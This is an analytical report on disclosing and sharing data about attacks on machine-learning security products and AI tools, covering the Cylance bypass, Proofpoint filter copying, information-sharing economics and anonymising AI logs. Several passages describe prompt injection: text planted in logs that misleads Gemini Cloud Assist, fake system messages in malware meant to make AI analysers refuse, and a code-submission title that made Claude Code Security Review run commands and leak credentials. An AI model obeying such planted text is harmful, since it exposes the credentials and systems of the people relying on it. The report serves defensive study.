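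BlackBerry (2019) replied on 21 July. It denied that the bypass was universal and said the technique defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. It had made the software that reads each file detect tampering, changed the model to recognise when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Ashkenazy had expected the repair to be slow because the preference for games existed to prevent false alarms, while Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, had expected it to be quick. The three-day turnaround supports Permeh's prediction, but BlackBerry gave no figures for how the changes affected false alarms.

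The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) then published its own account, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), on 1 August. *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed the public to it. Cylance had told CERT/CC that the bypass succeeded in half of its own tests, compared with about 85% of Skylight's. CERT/CC judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. The flaw received no CVE number.

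Customers were exposed for at least three days after publication, and had been exposed before it for as long as the model had favoured the game. CERT/CC expected any product that had connected to Cylance's servers since 21 July to have the patch, but BlackBerry announced that day that it had fixed only its cloud scoring and that customers' machines would be fixed within days. Computers that stayed offline had to wait longer. Cylance described the problem as "fully remediated", but CERT/CC doubted this. It thought the patch would stop Skylight's particular text but that the remaining features almost certainly left attackers room to tamper, and it advised customers to add other layers of detection.

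### Proofpoint, 2019 to 2020

Proofpoint sells software that filters companies' email. Its spam filter wrote scores into each message's technical headers, and some customers' mail systems returned undeliverable messages to the sender with those headers attached. An outsider could therefore send many messages and see their scores. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), the security researchers Pearce and Landers used such scores to train a copy of the filter, on which an attacker could test messages in private.

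Pearce and Landers presented the work at DerbyCon, a hacker conference, and released their code and the scored data. Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the code, *Proof-Pudding*, dates it to 9 September 2019. The CVE entry came more than six months later. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, reserved the number and published the official record, *CVE-2019-20634*, on the same day, 30 March 2020. Neither that record nor Proofpoint's advisory records when Proofpoint first heard of the problem.

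The catalogue's format did not suit the flaw well. The record identifies the affected software by a date, 8 September 2019, rather than by version numbers, as an ordinary entry would. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", a category for code that compares two values wrongly. Proofpoint's code need not have contained such an error. The flaw was that the filter revealed enough of its judgements for someone to imitate it.

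Proofpoint accepted in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that all versions of its Email Protection product were affected, but rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It pointed out that the copied engine looked only for spam, not malware, and that the researchers had modelled an interim score that the product did not use directly to block messages. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a newer engine whose scoring changed constantly and differed for each recipient. These are good reasons to expect a copy to go out of date quickly, but Proofpoint published no test of how well the copied model worked against a customer with all these protections.

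Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached a system that would return it. Customers could also turn off the score headers. Each customer had to make these changes itself, so exposure ended at different times, and some may never have made them. The attack code had been public for six months when the advisory appeared.

### CERT/CC's warning about a whole class

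On 19 March 2020, shortly before MITRE published the Proofpoint entry, CERT/CC issued a note about machine-learning classifiers in general. It covers models trained by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in the direction that reduces its errors. Nearly all neural networks are trained this way. An attacker can use the same calculation to work out how to change an input so that the model makes an error.

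The note defines the vulnerability formally. Suppose a trained model *f* gives an input *x* the label *y*, such as "malicious". An attacker can find another input *x′* that differs from *x* by less than some chosen amount *ε*, but that *f* gives an arbitrarily different label *y′*, such as "harmless". The definition fits images best, because a change too small for a person to see can alter an image's label. It fits malware less well, because Skylight's additions did not have to be small, as long as the program could still run.

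In the cases CERT/CC knew of, finding such an input took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. It mainly recommended adversarial training, in which the maker generates deceptive inputs and adds them to the training data. This makes attacks considerably harder but not impossible. It also advised placing other defences around the model, especially for security tools, which examine material that attackers have written. It warned against defences that clean up the input first or hide the model's gradients, because they stop working once the attacker knows about them.

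No company received advance notice, because the note was not about any particular product. As CERT/CC observed, makers tend not to disclose which algorithms they use, so a bank reading the note in 2020 could not easily tell whether it applied to the bank's fraud detector.

### Vulnerability or expected error

Every detector misses some attacks, and many security specialists see evasion as part of that ordinary failure rate. Martijn Grooten, then editor of the testing publication Virus Bulletin, told Vice that Skylight's result was simply "how AI works", because a malicious file that looks like a harmless one will pass. Permeh described such models as probabilistic and accepted that Cylance might have overestimated how safe certain files were. If every missed file counted as a vulnerability, each detector's maker would have to report thousands a day.

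However, a published error rate describes files that nobody picked for their ability to defeat the product. Skylight's method worked on most of the malware it tried, and unskilled attackers could apply it without rewriting anything. A customer who knew that PROTECT missed a small share of malware could not have told from that figure that an attacker could raise the share to 84% at will. An easy method that reliably produces misses is therefore a vulnerability, even though a single miss is only an error. This is a better distinction than one based on the type of technology.

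CERT/CC has since had to apply its own test to a similar case. On 9 March 2026 it published a note on antivirus products that failed to scan ZIP files whose headers an attacker had deliberately corrupted. It withdrew the finding on 24 March in *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026). It had believed that ordinary tools in Windows and Linux could still open the files, but further testing showed that they could not, so an attacker would need a special program already running on the victim's machine to recover the contents. CERT/CC reclassified the trick as a way to disguise files, which breaks no security boundary. It had contacted more than two dozen makers, and the only reply it published came from Cisco, which confirmed that its ClamAV scanner could not read such files but called the report "a hardening suggestion".

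The ZIP problem lay in how scanners read files, not in a learned model, but the same reasoning distinguishes it from the Cylance case. Malware with the game's text attached ran normally on the victim's computer, so the antivirus was the barrier that failed. Whether a flaw is called a vulnerability also affects how people respond. Skylight gave no warning because it did not think it had found a vulnerability, and Cisco only promised to consider a change in a future release.

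### Tools that follow the attacker's text

Many security products now include language models. Some summarise alerts for the staff who monitor a company's networks, while others analyse suspicious files or review new code. These tools can fail as Cylance's did, and they are also vulnerable to prompt injection because they read text that attackers wrote. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that attackers control many of the fields in a security log. For instance, a web server records the browser name sent by each visitor, who can replace it with any text.

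The security firm Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how text planted in a log entry could make Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google feature that summarises logs, show users a convincing link to a fraudulent site. Users would not see the planted text unless they opened the entry's details. Tenable told Google on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed the finding on 2 January and had a fix in place by 5 March 2025. Tenable published two weeks later, 90 days after its first report. The fix stopped log summaries from displaying clickable links, but the assistant still reads whatever an attacker writes in a log. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Tenet, an Israeli start-up that sells protection against takeovers of AI agents, had used planted text in logs and alerts to take over agents through the monitoring services of Cloudflare,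 Datadog and Sentry.

Attackers have begun to put text in malware to stop AI tools from analysing it. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* examines a malicious program for Apple computers that contains 38 fake system messages, written to make an AI tool abandon or refuse the analysis. SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident list, describes the deception as a success that enabled data theft. SentinelLABS makes the weaker claim that the messages were designed to disrupt analysis. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes an analysis of other spyware that begins with text likely to make a model refuse to examine it. Ordinary signatures and behavioural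 rules still catch that spyware, and it gets past only poorly designed systems that pass the start of a file straight to a language model and rely on the answer.

AI code reviewers are more dangerous to fool because many hold passwords and can run commands. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported in April 2026 on work by researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. One target was Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking code submissions for security problems. An attacker could write instructions in a submission's title that made the tool run commands and reveal secret credentials in its report. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, paid a $100 bounty and blocked one of the commands the attack used. Guan argued that the attack still worked in principle because the tool kept far more access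 than a review needs. GitHub called a related flaw in its Copilot agent a known limitation of the design.

Guan himself said that prompt injection of an AI security tool "is not a bug", since the tool is meant to read submissions. But a stranger who obtains a company's credentials has clearly broken a rule, so the makers had good reason to accept the reports. The flaw they can fix is the access they give the tool.

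An AI security tool can have flaws outside its model. CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, also ran a conventional checking program called RuboCop, but mistakenly left it outside the isolated environment meant to contain it. The security firm Kudelski Security used this to run its own code on CodeRabbit's servers, which gave it access to a million code repositories, according to the title of its article *How we exploited CodeRabbit*. While the attack ran, the AI reviewer correctly warned of a critical security risk in a comment, according to a passage from the article quoted on Hacker News.

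### What makers tell their customers

A maker that repairs such a tool has to decide whom to tell. Customers who know about a blind spot can add a second layer of detection and check what came in before the repair. But attackers can read a public notice too, and if the tool is a learned detector, the notice may still help them after the repair. CERT/CC thought that Skylight's method for finding the features a model relies on would probably work on other makers' products, so a notice about one product could also endanger customers who use a different one. The table compares the five cases.

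| Product | Maker informed | Repair | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance PROTECT | 18 July 2019 | Automatic, from 21 July 2019 | Skylight, 18 July 2019 |
| Proofpoint Email Protection | By March 2020 | Settings that customers change | Pearce and Landers, September 2019 |
| Gemini Cloud Assist | 19 December 2024 | On Google's servers, by 5 March 2025 | Tenable, 19 March 2025 |
| CodeRabbit | 24 January 2025 | On its own servers, within 12 hours | Kudelski Security, August 2025 |
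| Claude Code Security Review | Before April 2026 | Partial | Guan, April 2026 |

In each case, the public learned of the flaw from the people who found it. A table like this cannot include flaws that a maker found and fixed without telling anyone, so such silent fixes are probably more common than these cases suggest.

Silent repair is easiest to defend when the maker runs every copy of the product. CodeRabbit disabled the faulty component within an hour and replaced its credentials within three. BeyondMachines' *CodeRabbit patches remote code execution flaw exposing repositories* advised readers that there was little they could do, and noted that the flaw had no CVE number. But CodeRabbit did not publish its own account, *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), until 19 August, almost seven months after the repair. It reported no evidence that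 anyone had accessed customer data. If CodeRabbit had told customers in January, they could have checked their own repositories for unexplained changes and replaced any passwords stored there, without relying on that finding.

A vendor's silence about a flaw does more harm when customers run the software themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none of the three companies published an advisory or requested a CVE number for the flaws Guan had found, which left users of older versions unaware that they were at risk. Customers can use software to scan for components with CVE numbers, but the scan will miss a flaw that has none. Qodo, which makes another AI code reviewer, told users in *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* that they did not need to do anything. But its fix also covered an open-source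 version, and people who run their own copy normally have to install it themselves.

Private notice suits flaws that customers must repair, as Proofpoint's customers had to. The company could have written to them in autumn 2019, and its advisory invited them to ask their representative for a free check of their settings. But the flaw would probably not have stayed secret, since a product with thousands of customers has some careless ones and may have some hostile ones. Skylight bought its copy of PROTECT. Private notice works better when there are few customers and they need only a short head start before the public hears.

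A public notice helps attackers least when the attack is already public. By the time Proofpoint published its advisory, attackers had had the code for six months, so the advice to change two settings helped customers far more than it helped attackers. CERT/CC's note on Cylance gave the date of the patch, described the type of manipulation and advised customers to add other defences, but left out the text that fooled the model. An attacker reading it would have learned that the weakness existed, which Skylight had already announced, but would still have had to find a working example. Skylight's work suggests that this would take two skilled people about a week, so the maker has to get the repair onto customers' machines in that time.

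Makers that ignore reports leave their customers worst off. Kudelski said in August 2025 that other companies it had contacted about similar flaws "never responded at all" and that their products were still vulnerable.

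## Does sharing attack data speed up defence?

A warning about an attack helps only the organisations that it reaches before the attacker does.

### How many victims a warning saves

Suppose an attacker uses one method against 100 organisations, one an hour, and none of them would stop it unaided. The first victim detects the attack after 6 hours and takes 2 more to check its findings and share them. The other organisations then need 4 hours to use the warning to block the attack. By then, 12 hours after the attack began, the attacker has hit 12 organisations, and the warning protects the other 88. If the attacker hits ten an hour instead, the campaign ends after 10 hours, before the warning can protect anyone.

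More generally, if the attacker hits *r* organisations an hour and the warning takes *T* hours to have an effect, the number of victims is *r* × *T*, up to the total number of targets. The table gives the number of victims out of 100 targets.

| Attacks per hour | Warning works after 12 hours | After 6 hours | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

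The 6-hour column shows the result if the first victim immediately warns everyone else and they immediately block the attack. At ten attacks an hour, this would save 40 organisations. Saving more would require the first victim to detect the attack sooner.

The example assumes that every organisation receives and uses the warning. If only half do, the slow attacker hits the first 12 and then half of the remaining 88, for a total of 56. The example also assumes that the attack stays recognisable. If the warning gives only the address of the attacker's server, and the attacker changes servers every ten hours, each address is out of date before anyone blocks it. All 100 organisations then become victims, even though everyone shared promptly.

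### Phishing sites that only a rival knew about

Banks hire specialist companies to get fake copies of their websites taken down. In 2008 Tyler Moore of Harvard and Richard Clayton of Cambridge published a study of six months of phishing-site lists from several sources, including two of these companies (abstract reprinted in CircleID, 2008). Clayton explained in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* (Light Blue Touchpaper) that both companies gave their lists to the researchers but not to each other. A company hired by a bank could therefore do nothing about a fake site that its competitor had already listed.

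According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, each of the two companies had about 50 to 100 banks as clients, and the company with the contract was unaware of more than a third of the pages impersonating its banks. A company could usually remove a page within 24 hours of learning about it. Pages stayed up about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned of them after someone else had. Moore and Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk, counting only the gaps between these two companies.

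The researchers called the model behind the dollar figure "rough and ready". The figures in days are firmer, but they come from comparing sites that a company knew about with sites that it did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, sites that are hard to find may also be hosted by companies that are slow to act, in which case sharing would save only part of the five days. The researchers were not sure why the unnoticed sites came down at all, but their best guess was that somebody had complained directly to the internet provider.

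Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* proposed that anti-phishing companies exchange their raw lists of suspected sites without checking them first. Each company would then pick out the sites that imitated its own clients. Leaving the checking to the recipient would avoid most of the delay between detecting a site and passing it on.

### An open blocklist during the pandemic

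The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition checked data before sharing it. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Sophos founded it in March 2020 as a group on the chat service Slack, for sharing data on criminals who exploited the pandemic. Anyone could join, and more than 4,000 people and organisations did within three months. Anyone could also download its list of malicious web domains for free, whereas most sharing groups admit only members who contribute. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) tracked the 46,832 domains that appeared on the list up to July 2020.

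For each domain, they checked whether other defences had acted before the coalition listed it. These were the companies that register and manage domain names, which can switch a domain off, and Google Safe Browsing, which provides the warnings in major web browsers. The other defences had acted first for 58.4% of all the domains, but for only 25.1% of the domains with a pandemic-related word in their names. The coalition's list therefore gave either the earliest warning or the only one for about three quarters of the pandemic domains.

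That result favours open sharing, but it rests on 1,229 domains, or 2.6% of the list. More of the listed domains contained the word "whatsapp". Some domains that nobody else acted on were also not threats. The researchers visited 250 domains within four hours of listing and found visible abuse on 26, while 71% were already unreachable.

Bouwman and colleagues attribute the drift away from the pandemic to how the coalition screened submissions. It used VirusTotal, a service that checks a file or web address with dozens of security scanners. The coalition automatically listed domains flagged by ten or more scanners and dropped those flagged by fewer than four. Volunteers were supposed to review the rest. But only about 20 of the scanners recognised more than a small share of the listed domains, so roughly half of the useful scanners had to recognise a threat before the coalition would warn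 anyone about it. The rule kept false alarms low, with three legitimate sites in the sample of 250, but it let through only 5.14% of the domains that members submitted to the coalition's main exchange. Most of the list came from security companies.

Sharing had its clearest effect on Quad9, a free service that translates domain names into internet addresses and refuses to do so for malicious ones. Quad9 blocked as few as 30% of the domains on the coalition's list before it began using the list on 6 May 2020, and nearly all of them afterwards. This shows that a recipient can act on shared data almost at once if its systems read the list automatically. These figures do not measure how many people would otherwise have visited those sites.

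### How old the data is when it arrives

Shared threat data can be accurate and still arrive too late. For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, Jin, Kim and colleagues collected records dated October 2014 to April 2023 from ten public sources. The records were in STIX, the standard format for threat data, and about 6 million remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They compared the date of each record with the date the same item first appeared on VirusTotal and two similar services.

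About 72% of web addresses appeared in the shared data on or before the day they reached VirusTotal, but file fingerprints were much slower. The first known sample of Mirai, a program that builds networks of hijacked devices, took 43 days to appear in IBM's shared data and 55 days to appear in AlienVault's, a large open exchange. For the WannaCry ransomware, the delays were 109 and 96 days. None of the other sources contained either sample. Fingerprints of later variants arrived sooner, after 10 to 50 days on average, but Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which 54% of malware samples were active for only 24 hours. A fingerprint that arrives a month late will therefore seldom prevent an infection, though it can still help a company find one that has already happened.

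The contents were also narrower than the format allows, with simple indicators making up more than 90% of the records. In the older version of the format, only 0.09% of the indicators came with a detection rule that security software could run. Recipients therefore had to write their own rules or only block individual addresses and files, which attackers can replace.

The public sources together produced 2,063 unique records a day, while the testing institute AV-TEST logged over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since many of those programs are near copies and one shared address may expose thousands of them. The lack of overlap between sources matters more, because only about 4% of the records duplicated those of another provider. An organisation that follows one source therefore misses most of what the others publish.

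Errors add to the recipient's work. About 19% of the records that were supposed to name an attacker named a malicious program or technique instead. Jin and colleagues also checked about 670,000 indicators with VirusTotal. At least one scanner recognised 97% of the web addresses, but only half of the IP addresses and 40% of the domains. The researchers note that some of the unrecognised indicators may be real threats that the scanners missed. Still, a company that blocks them all automatically could cut off legitimate sites, and checking each by hand takes up the time that sharing was meant to save.

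Because the study covers only public sources, it leaves open whether paying customers get fresher data.

### Following marked files through the industry

*Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured where the delays arise. The researchers wrote a harmless program that imitates software for recording keystrokes, and submitted a unique copy to each of 30 security vendors. Whenever someone ran a copy, it contacted a web address that was unique to that run and encoded the copy's history. It also left behind a new marked copy of itself. By logging these contacts, the researchers could see who had analysed a file, who had received it from whom, and when. They also checked whether browsers, domain-name services and registrars had started blocking the addresses.

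Two thirds of the vendors analysed the file, nearly always within 30 minutes, but only 17% passed on what they had found. Four vendors acted as hubs, collecting data from many sources and sending it on, while most of the others only received data. One antivirus company appears to have held its findings for about two days before they reached a hub, after which the number of analyses jumped. In the example of 100 organisations, taking 48 hours instead of 2 to pass on the warning would raise the number of victims from 12 to 58.

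All nine domains used in the tests were eventually blocked or suspended. When domain-name services blocked a domain, they took between an hour and two days, while registrars took 8 to 11 days to suspend one. Galloway and colleagues estimate that slow sharing lengthened the time to a block or suspension by up to 20%. If so, most of the wait had causes that faster sharing would not address, such as the extra scrutiny registrars apply before suspending a customer's domain.

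Information also got lost between different kinds of indicator. On average, 27.5 scanners on VirusTotal recognised a test program as malicious, but only about three flagged the web address the program contacted. An organisation that blocks addresses but does not scan files would have gained little from the file detections.

Nine domains are too few to estimate blocking times precisely. The program sent to the vendors also had no victims, and vendors may move faster when customers are losing money. On the other hand, the researchers used only vendors that accept files from the public for free, and these vendors presumably expect to share what they receive.

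### The US government's automated exchange

Governments have tried to shorten these delays by connecting organisations' computers directly. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law) required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a system for receiving threat data from companies. The cybersecurity agency CISA runs the resulting free service, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). It removes the sender's name from indicators and relays them between computers in real time.

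CISA's automated threat-sharing service was fast but still lost users, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
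| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The collapse in 2022 happened mainly because one federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing them. The recovery in 2024 came from one security company that joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection, which is open to all participants. The 2024 total also looks inflated, because it combines the public and federal collections, and the company put more than 4 million indicators into each. Participation, a better measure of how widely a warning would spread, was still 65% below its peak.

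The auditors faulted CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that the previous audit, in 2024, made the same criticism. But weak recruitment does not explain why existing members left. CISA officials told the auditors that the volume of data bothered members less than the difficulty of filtering it for threats to their own industry. Some members' security devices could hold only a limited number of indicators, and these members preferred smaller lists made for their sector. Many commercial products also did not support the latest version of the exchange format. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found that the quality of the information improved little even while membership was growing.

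CISA concluded that speed had been the priority at first, and that users now also wanted context and precision. The version of the exchange it introduced in March 2022 already scored each indicator so that members could filter out the doubtful ones.

None of these figures measures whether the exchange stopped any attacks. The auditors surveyed 135 participants, and ten replied, all private organisations. Those interviewed found the service useful, but members who had stopped paying attention were probably less likely to answer. The exchange cost about $1 million a month to run. According to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025), CISA decided to keep it going even if the 2015 sharing law expired.

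### Why firms share too little

Economists explain much of this reluctance by free riding, which means benefiting from what others provide without contributing. Suppose two banks would each need to spend 100 on security if they worked alone, and half of what either learns from its spending is useful to the other. If both share everything, each can spend about 67, because the other's findings are worth another 33. If one bank stops sharing but still receives its partner's findings, the partner has to spend 100 again. The bank that stopped gets findings worth 50 from that spending, so it spends only 50 itself. Each bank is tempted to do this, and if both do, they each spend 100.

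In the model Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) present in *Sharing information on computer systems security*, firms that share security information spend less on security and can still end up better protected. Without an outside incentive, however, each firm tries to rely on the others' spending and withholds its own findings, and the firms together spend too little.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, modelled firms that compete for customers and found instead that sharing and investment in security technology reinforce each other. In their model, sharing was more valuable in industries where the firms' products are close substitutes.

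Whether sharing can replace a firm's own spending depends largely on what the firm receives. A finished blocklist can replace some of the work of an analyst who would otherwise have compiled one. A description of an attacker's method is useful only to a firm that already has the staff and equipment to look for it. Experience with AIS suggests that organisations often lack the means to do this, since CISA officials listed a lack of resources and of suitable software among the barriers for federal agencies. More sharing would achieve little for such organisations unless they also spent more.

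Competition gives security companies a further reason to hold back, because threat data is part of what they sell. Clayton's slides for a talk, published by the University of Cambridge (2008), describe take-down companies that sold their lists of phishing sites but did not share them. When Moore and Clayton proposed that rivals exchange lists, Eric Olson, a vice president of the take-down company Cyveillance, objected in a comment on their article. He argued that finding phishing sites takes expensive technology and staff, and that companies forced to give the results to "their feebler competitors" would move into other business, leaving banks with the worst suppliers. Olson's company stood to lose from the proposal, but he was describing a free-rider problem, in which some companies benefit from work that others do.

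Moore and Clayton's counterexample was the antivirus industry, whose members have exchanged samples of malicious code since the early 1990s and still compete. Olson did not accept the parallel. Moore and Clayton also pointed out that the banks would gain most from sharing and were the ones paying, so they could demand it in their contracts. That seems more practical, because a company would then be paid for the lists it passes on. Galloway and colleagues note that delay can be profitable too, since a vendor that holds data back for a while can offer its customers exclusive access to it.

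Many groups deal with free riders by admitting only firms that contribute. This keeps out small organisations that have little to offer but may need the warnings most. The COVID-19 coalition did not require contributions. Of the 738 people admitted to its main exchange, 47 submitted anything, and ten of them made 90% of the contributions. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that this openness may have deterred some firms, because they could not know whether a competitor would use their data commercially.

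A rule that members must contribute also encourages them to send poor data. *Beyond Free Riding* (Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) points out that groups usually judge members by the number of indicators they send, a test that a firm can easily meet by forwarding raw, unchecked alerts. It proposes comparing each contribution with a trusted reference collection and scoring it for correctness, relevance to other members, usefulness and uniqueness. If an indicator is missing from the collection, software predicts its label from similar indicators. This could work well for variants of familiar malware, but for an entirely new kind of attack it could repeat the coalition's mistake of judging new threats by what others already know.

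### What carries over to attacks on AI models

All of these measurements concern files, web addresses and domains, not prompts or jailbreaks, so applying them to AI models takes some inference. Free riding and rivalry should carry over most directly, because developers of the leading models compete for the same customers and a report of a working jailbreak can embarrass the company that sends it.

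Indicators of attacks on AI are likely to go out of date faster than indicators of phishing. An attacker can reword a prompt in seconds, and changing one word changes its fingerprint, whereas a new phishing site needs at least a new address. Blocking the jailbreak strings that Zou and colleagues published had the same weakness. Exact prompts would probably stop being useful soon after they were shared, like the address of a server that moves every ten hours.

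Descriptions of an attack method stay useful for longer than the exact strings attackers use. Microsoft found links that planted preferences in AI assistants using 50 different prompts, but the prompts had the same structure and similar vocabulary, so one search pattern could find many of them. However, descriptions take more work to act on, because a developer can block a known string within minutes but has to build a filter or retrain a model to block a method, then check that ordinary requests still get through.

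A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has an advantage over the organisations in the earlier studies, because it can change the safeguards for all its users at once, without waiting for a registrar. Warnings also need to reach only a few companies. The developer of an open model, however, cannot change the copies that people have downloaded.

Because there are few developers, an attacker can also try a jailbreak on five companies' models within minutes, so a warning will arrive too late to stop the first attempts and can only prevent later use. Suppose people use a jailbreak 100 times a day on each of five models. The first developer notices on day 10 and warns the others, who block it on day 12. If they would otherwise have blocked it on day 30, the warning prevents 18 days of use on four models, or 7,200 uses. But if users find wording that gets past the new block after three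 days, the warning prevents only 1,200 uses. For jailbreaks, how long a defence lasts can therefore matter more than whether the warning took two hours or two days.

Recipients would also need to test a shared attack on their own models, because the same text can affect two companies' models in opposite ways, as it did in the trials in *The Injection Paradox*. This testing would cause a delay that companies receiving a list of phishing sites do not face.

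Direct evidence would have to come from an experiment or from developers that already exchange such reports, as some members of the Frontier Model Forum do. An experiment could adapt Galloway and colleagues' method. Researchers could report a harmless marked prompt to one developer, with its consent, and record when other developers' models begin to refuse it. They could then reword the prompt and see whether the models still refuse.

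## Can attack data be anonymised and still be useful?

An AI developer that warns others about a jailbreak or a planted instruction usually has to share part of the conversation where it appeared. The developer can remove or disguise the private details, but recipients often need some of those details to recognise the attack.

### What a chatbot's log contains

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that books appointments. A patient pastes in a letter that contains hidden instructions for the chatbot, and the hospital's filter flags the message. The hospital's report might include the following.

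| Part of the report | Example | Whom it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | m.keller84 | The patient |
| Internet address | 203.0.113.7 | The patient's household |
| Browser headers | Preferred language, browser and version | The patient, together with the address |
| Message | The letter, with a doctor's name and a diagnosis | The patient, the doctor and the hospital |
| Chatbot's instructions | The hospital's name and booking rules | The hospital |
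| Filter result | The rule that matched and its score | The hospital's defences |
| Contact | An analyst's name and email address | The source of the report |

Researchers use harmless-looking browser headers to tell people apart. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. It treats each combination of disguised internet address, language header and browser header as one user's identity.

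The patient, the hospital and the source of the report need different things hidden. The patient does not want strangers to learn the diagnosis. The hospital may be willing to tell the filter's supplier about the attack but not the press. The source may be an outside security firm whose contract forbids naming clients. Deleting the account name partly protects the patient but leaves the hospital's name in the chatbot's instructions. Deleting both still leaves the analyst's email address.

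Standard formats for threat data can include sensitive details. In *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence*, Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues (2017) marked what a report on the Code Red worm exposed, including the contact's name and email, the times and the addresses of the targeted machines. They then scored each format by its fields, giving each field four points for personal data, two for sensitive business data and one for data that allows inferences. STIX scored 36, while a CVE record scored 1. The weights are illustrative, and the scores count every field a format offers, even if the sender leaves it blank.

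### Removing names and details

The simplest technique is to delete identifying details or replace them with placeholders. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a system built at Microsoft for passing warnings about prompt injection between AI services that are not allowed to exchange users' prompts. Its first step turns "Transfer $5000 from John Smith's account 123456789" into "Transfer [AMOUNT] from [PERSON]'s account [ACCOUNT]". In the prompts tested, people's names were the most common detail to remove. Some of those names may belong to people who made no attack, because filters also flag harmless messages.

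Placeholders keep the structure of the command but remove the values. If an attacker always asks for sums just below the limit at which a bank checks transfers by hand, the [AMOUNT] placeholder hides that pattern. Deleting whole fields loses more. In Blue41's test of Bunq, the attack was in a payment description, which a cautious privacy team might delete first because customers write personal notes there. Mohaisen and colleagues suspect that such context is often as important as the indicators, though they did not measure this.

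### Identifying people from the remaining text

Deleting names does not make a text anonymous if the rest of it describes somebody recognisable. Until recently, identifying that person took a skilled investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents with web search could do it. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to find each person. It correctly named 226 (67%) and wrongly named 25, at $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers acknowledge that people who publish their LinkedIn address are easier to find than most.

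*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports a lower identification rate for a real release of conversations. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews that its AI conducted with people about their work, after removing identifying details. Wen and Li matched 43 of them (3.4%) to named individuals, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the matches. To test models against known answers, they wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people. The best AI models identified 47% to 48% of these people. Some open models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training.

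Wen and Li then tested defences on a sample of the interviews whose subjects a model could identify. After they masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of cases. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, though several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details would also be risky in threat data, because a recipient might act on them.

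Pham and colleagues studied a situation closer to sharing between AI companies, in which a company that already has a user's older conversations tries to recognise that user's new, anonymous ones. They converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looked for the nearest match. With a threshold that wrongly accepted 10% of unknown users as known, they linked at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of users of AI coding agents, and for up to 10% of WildChat users. The coding group had only about 30 known users, while the WildChat group had 500 to 1,500. Tools that rewrite prompts in a neutral style made almost no difference, probably in part because a user counted as identified if a single conversation was linked to them.

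A developer that receives another developer's logs would be in a similar position, because many people use more than one assistant. But the risk varies with the attack. A jailbreak copied from a public forum reveals little about the person who pasted it. A prompt injection usually arrives among the victim's own emails or documents, so the log contains the kind of detail these agents search for.

### Shortening or scrambling internet addresses

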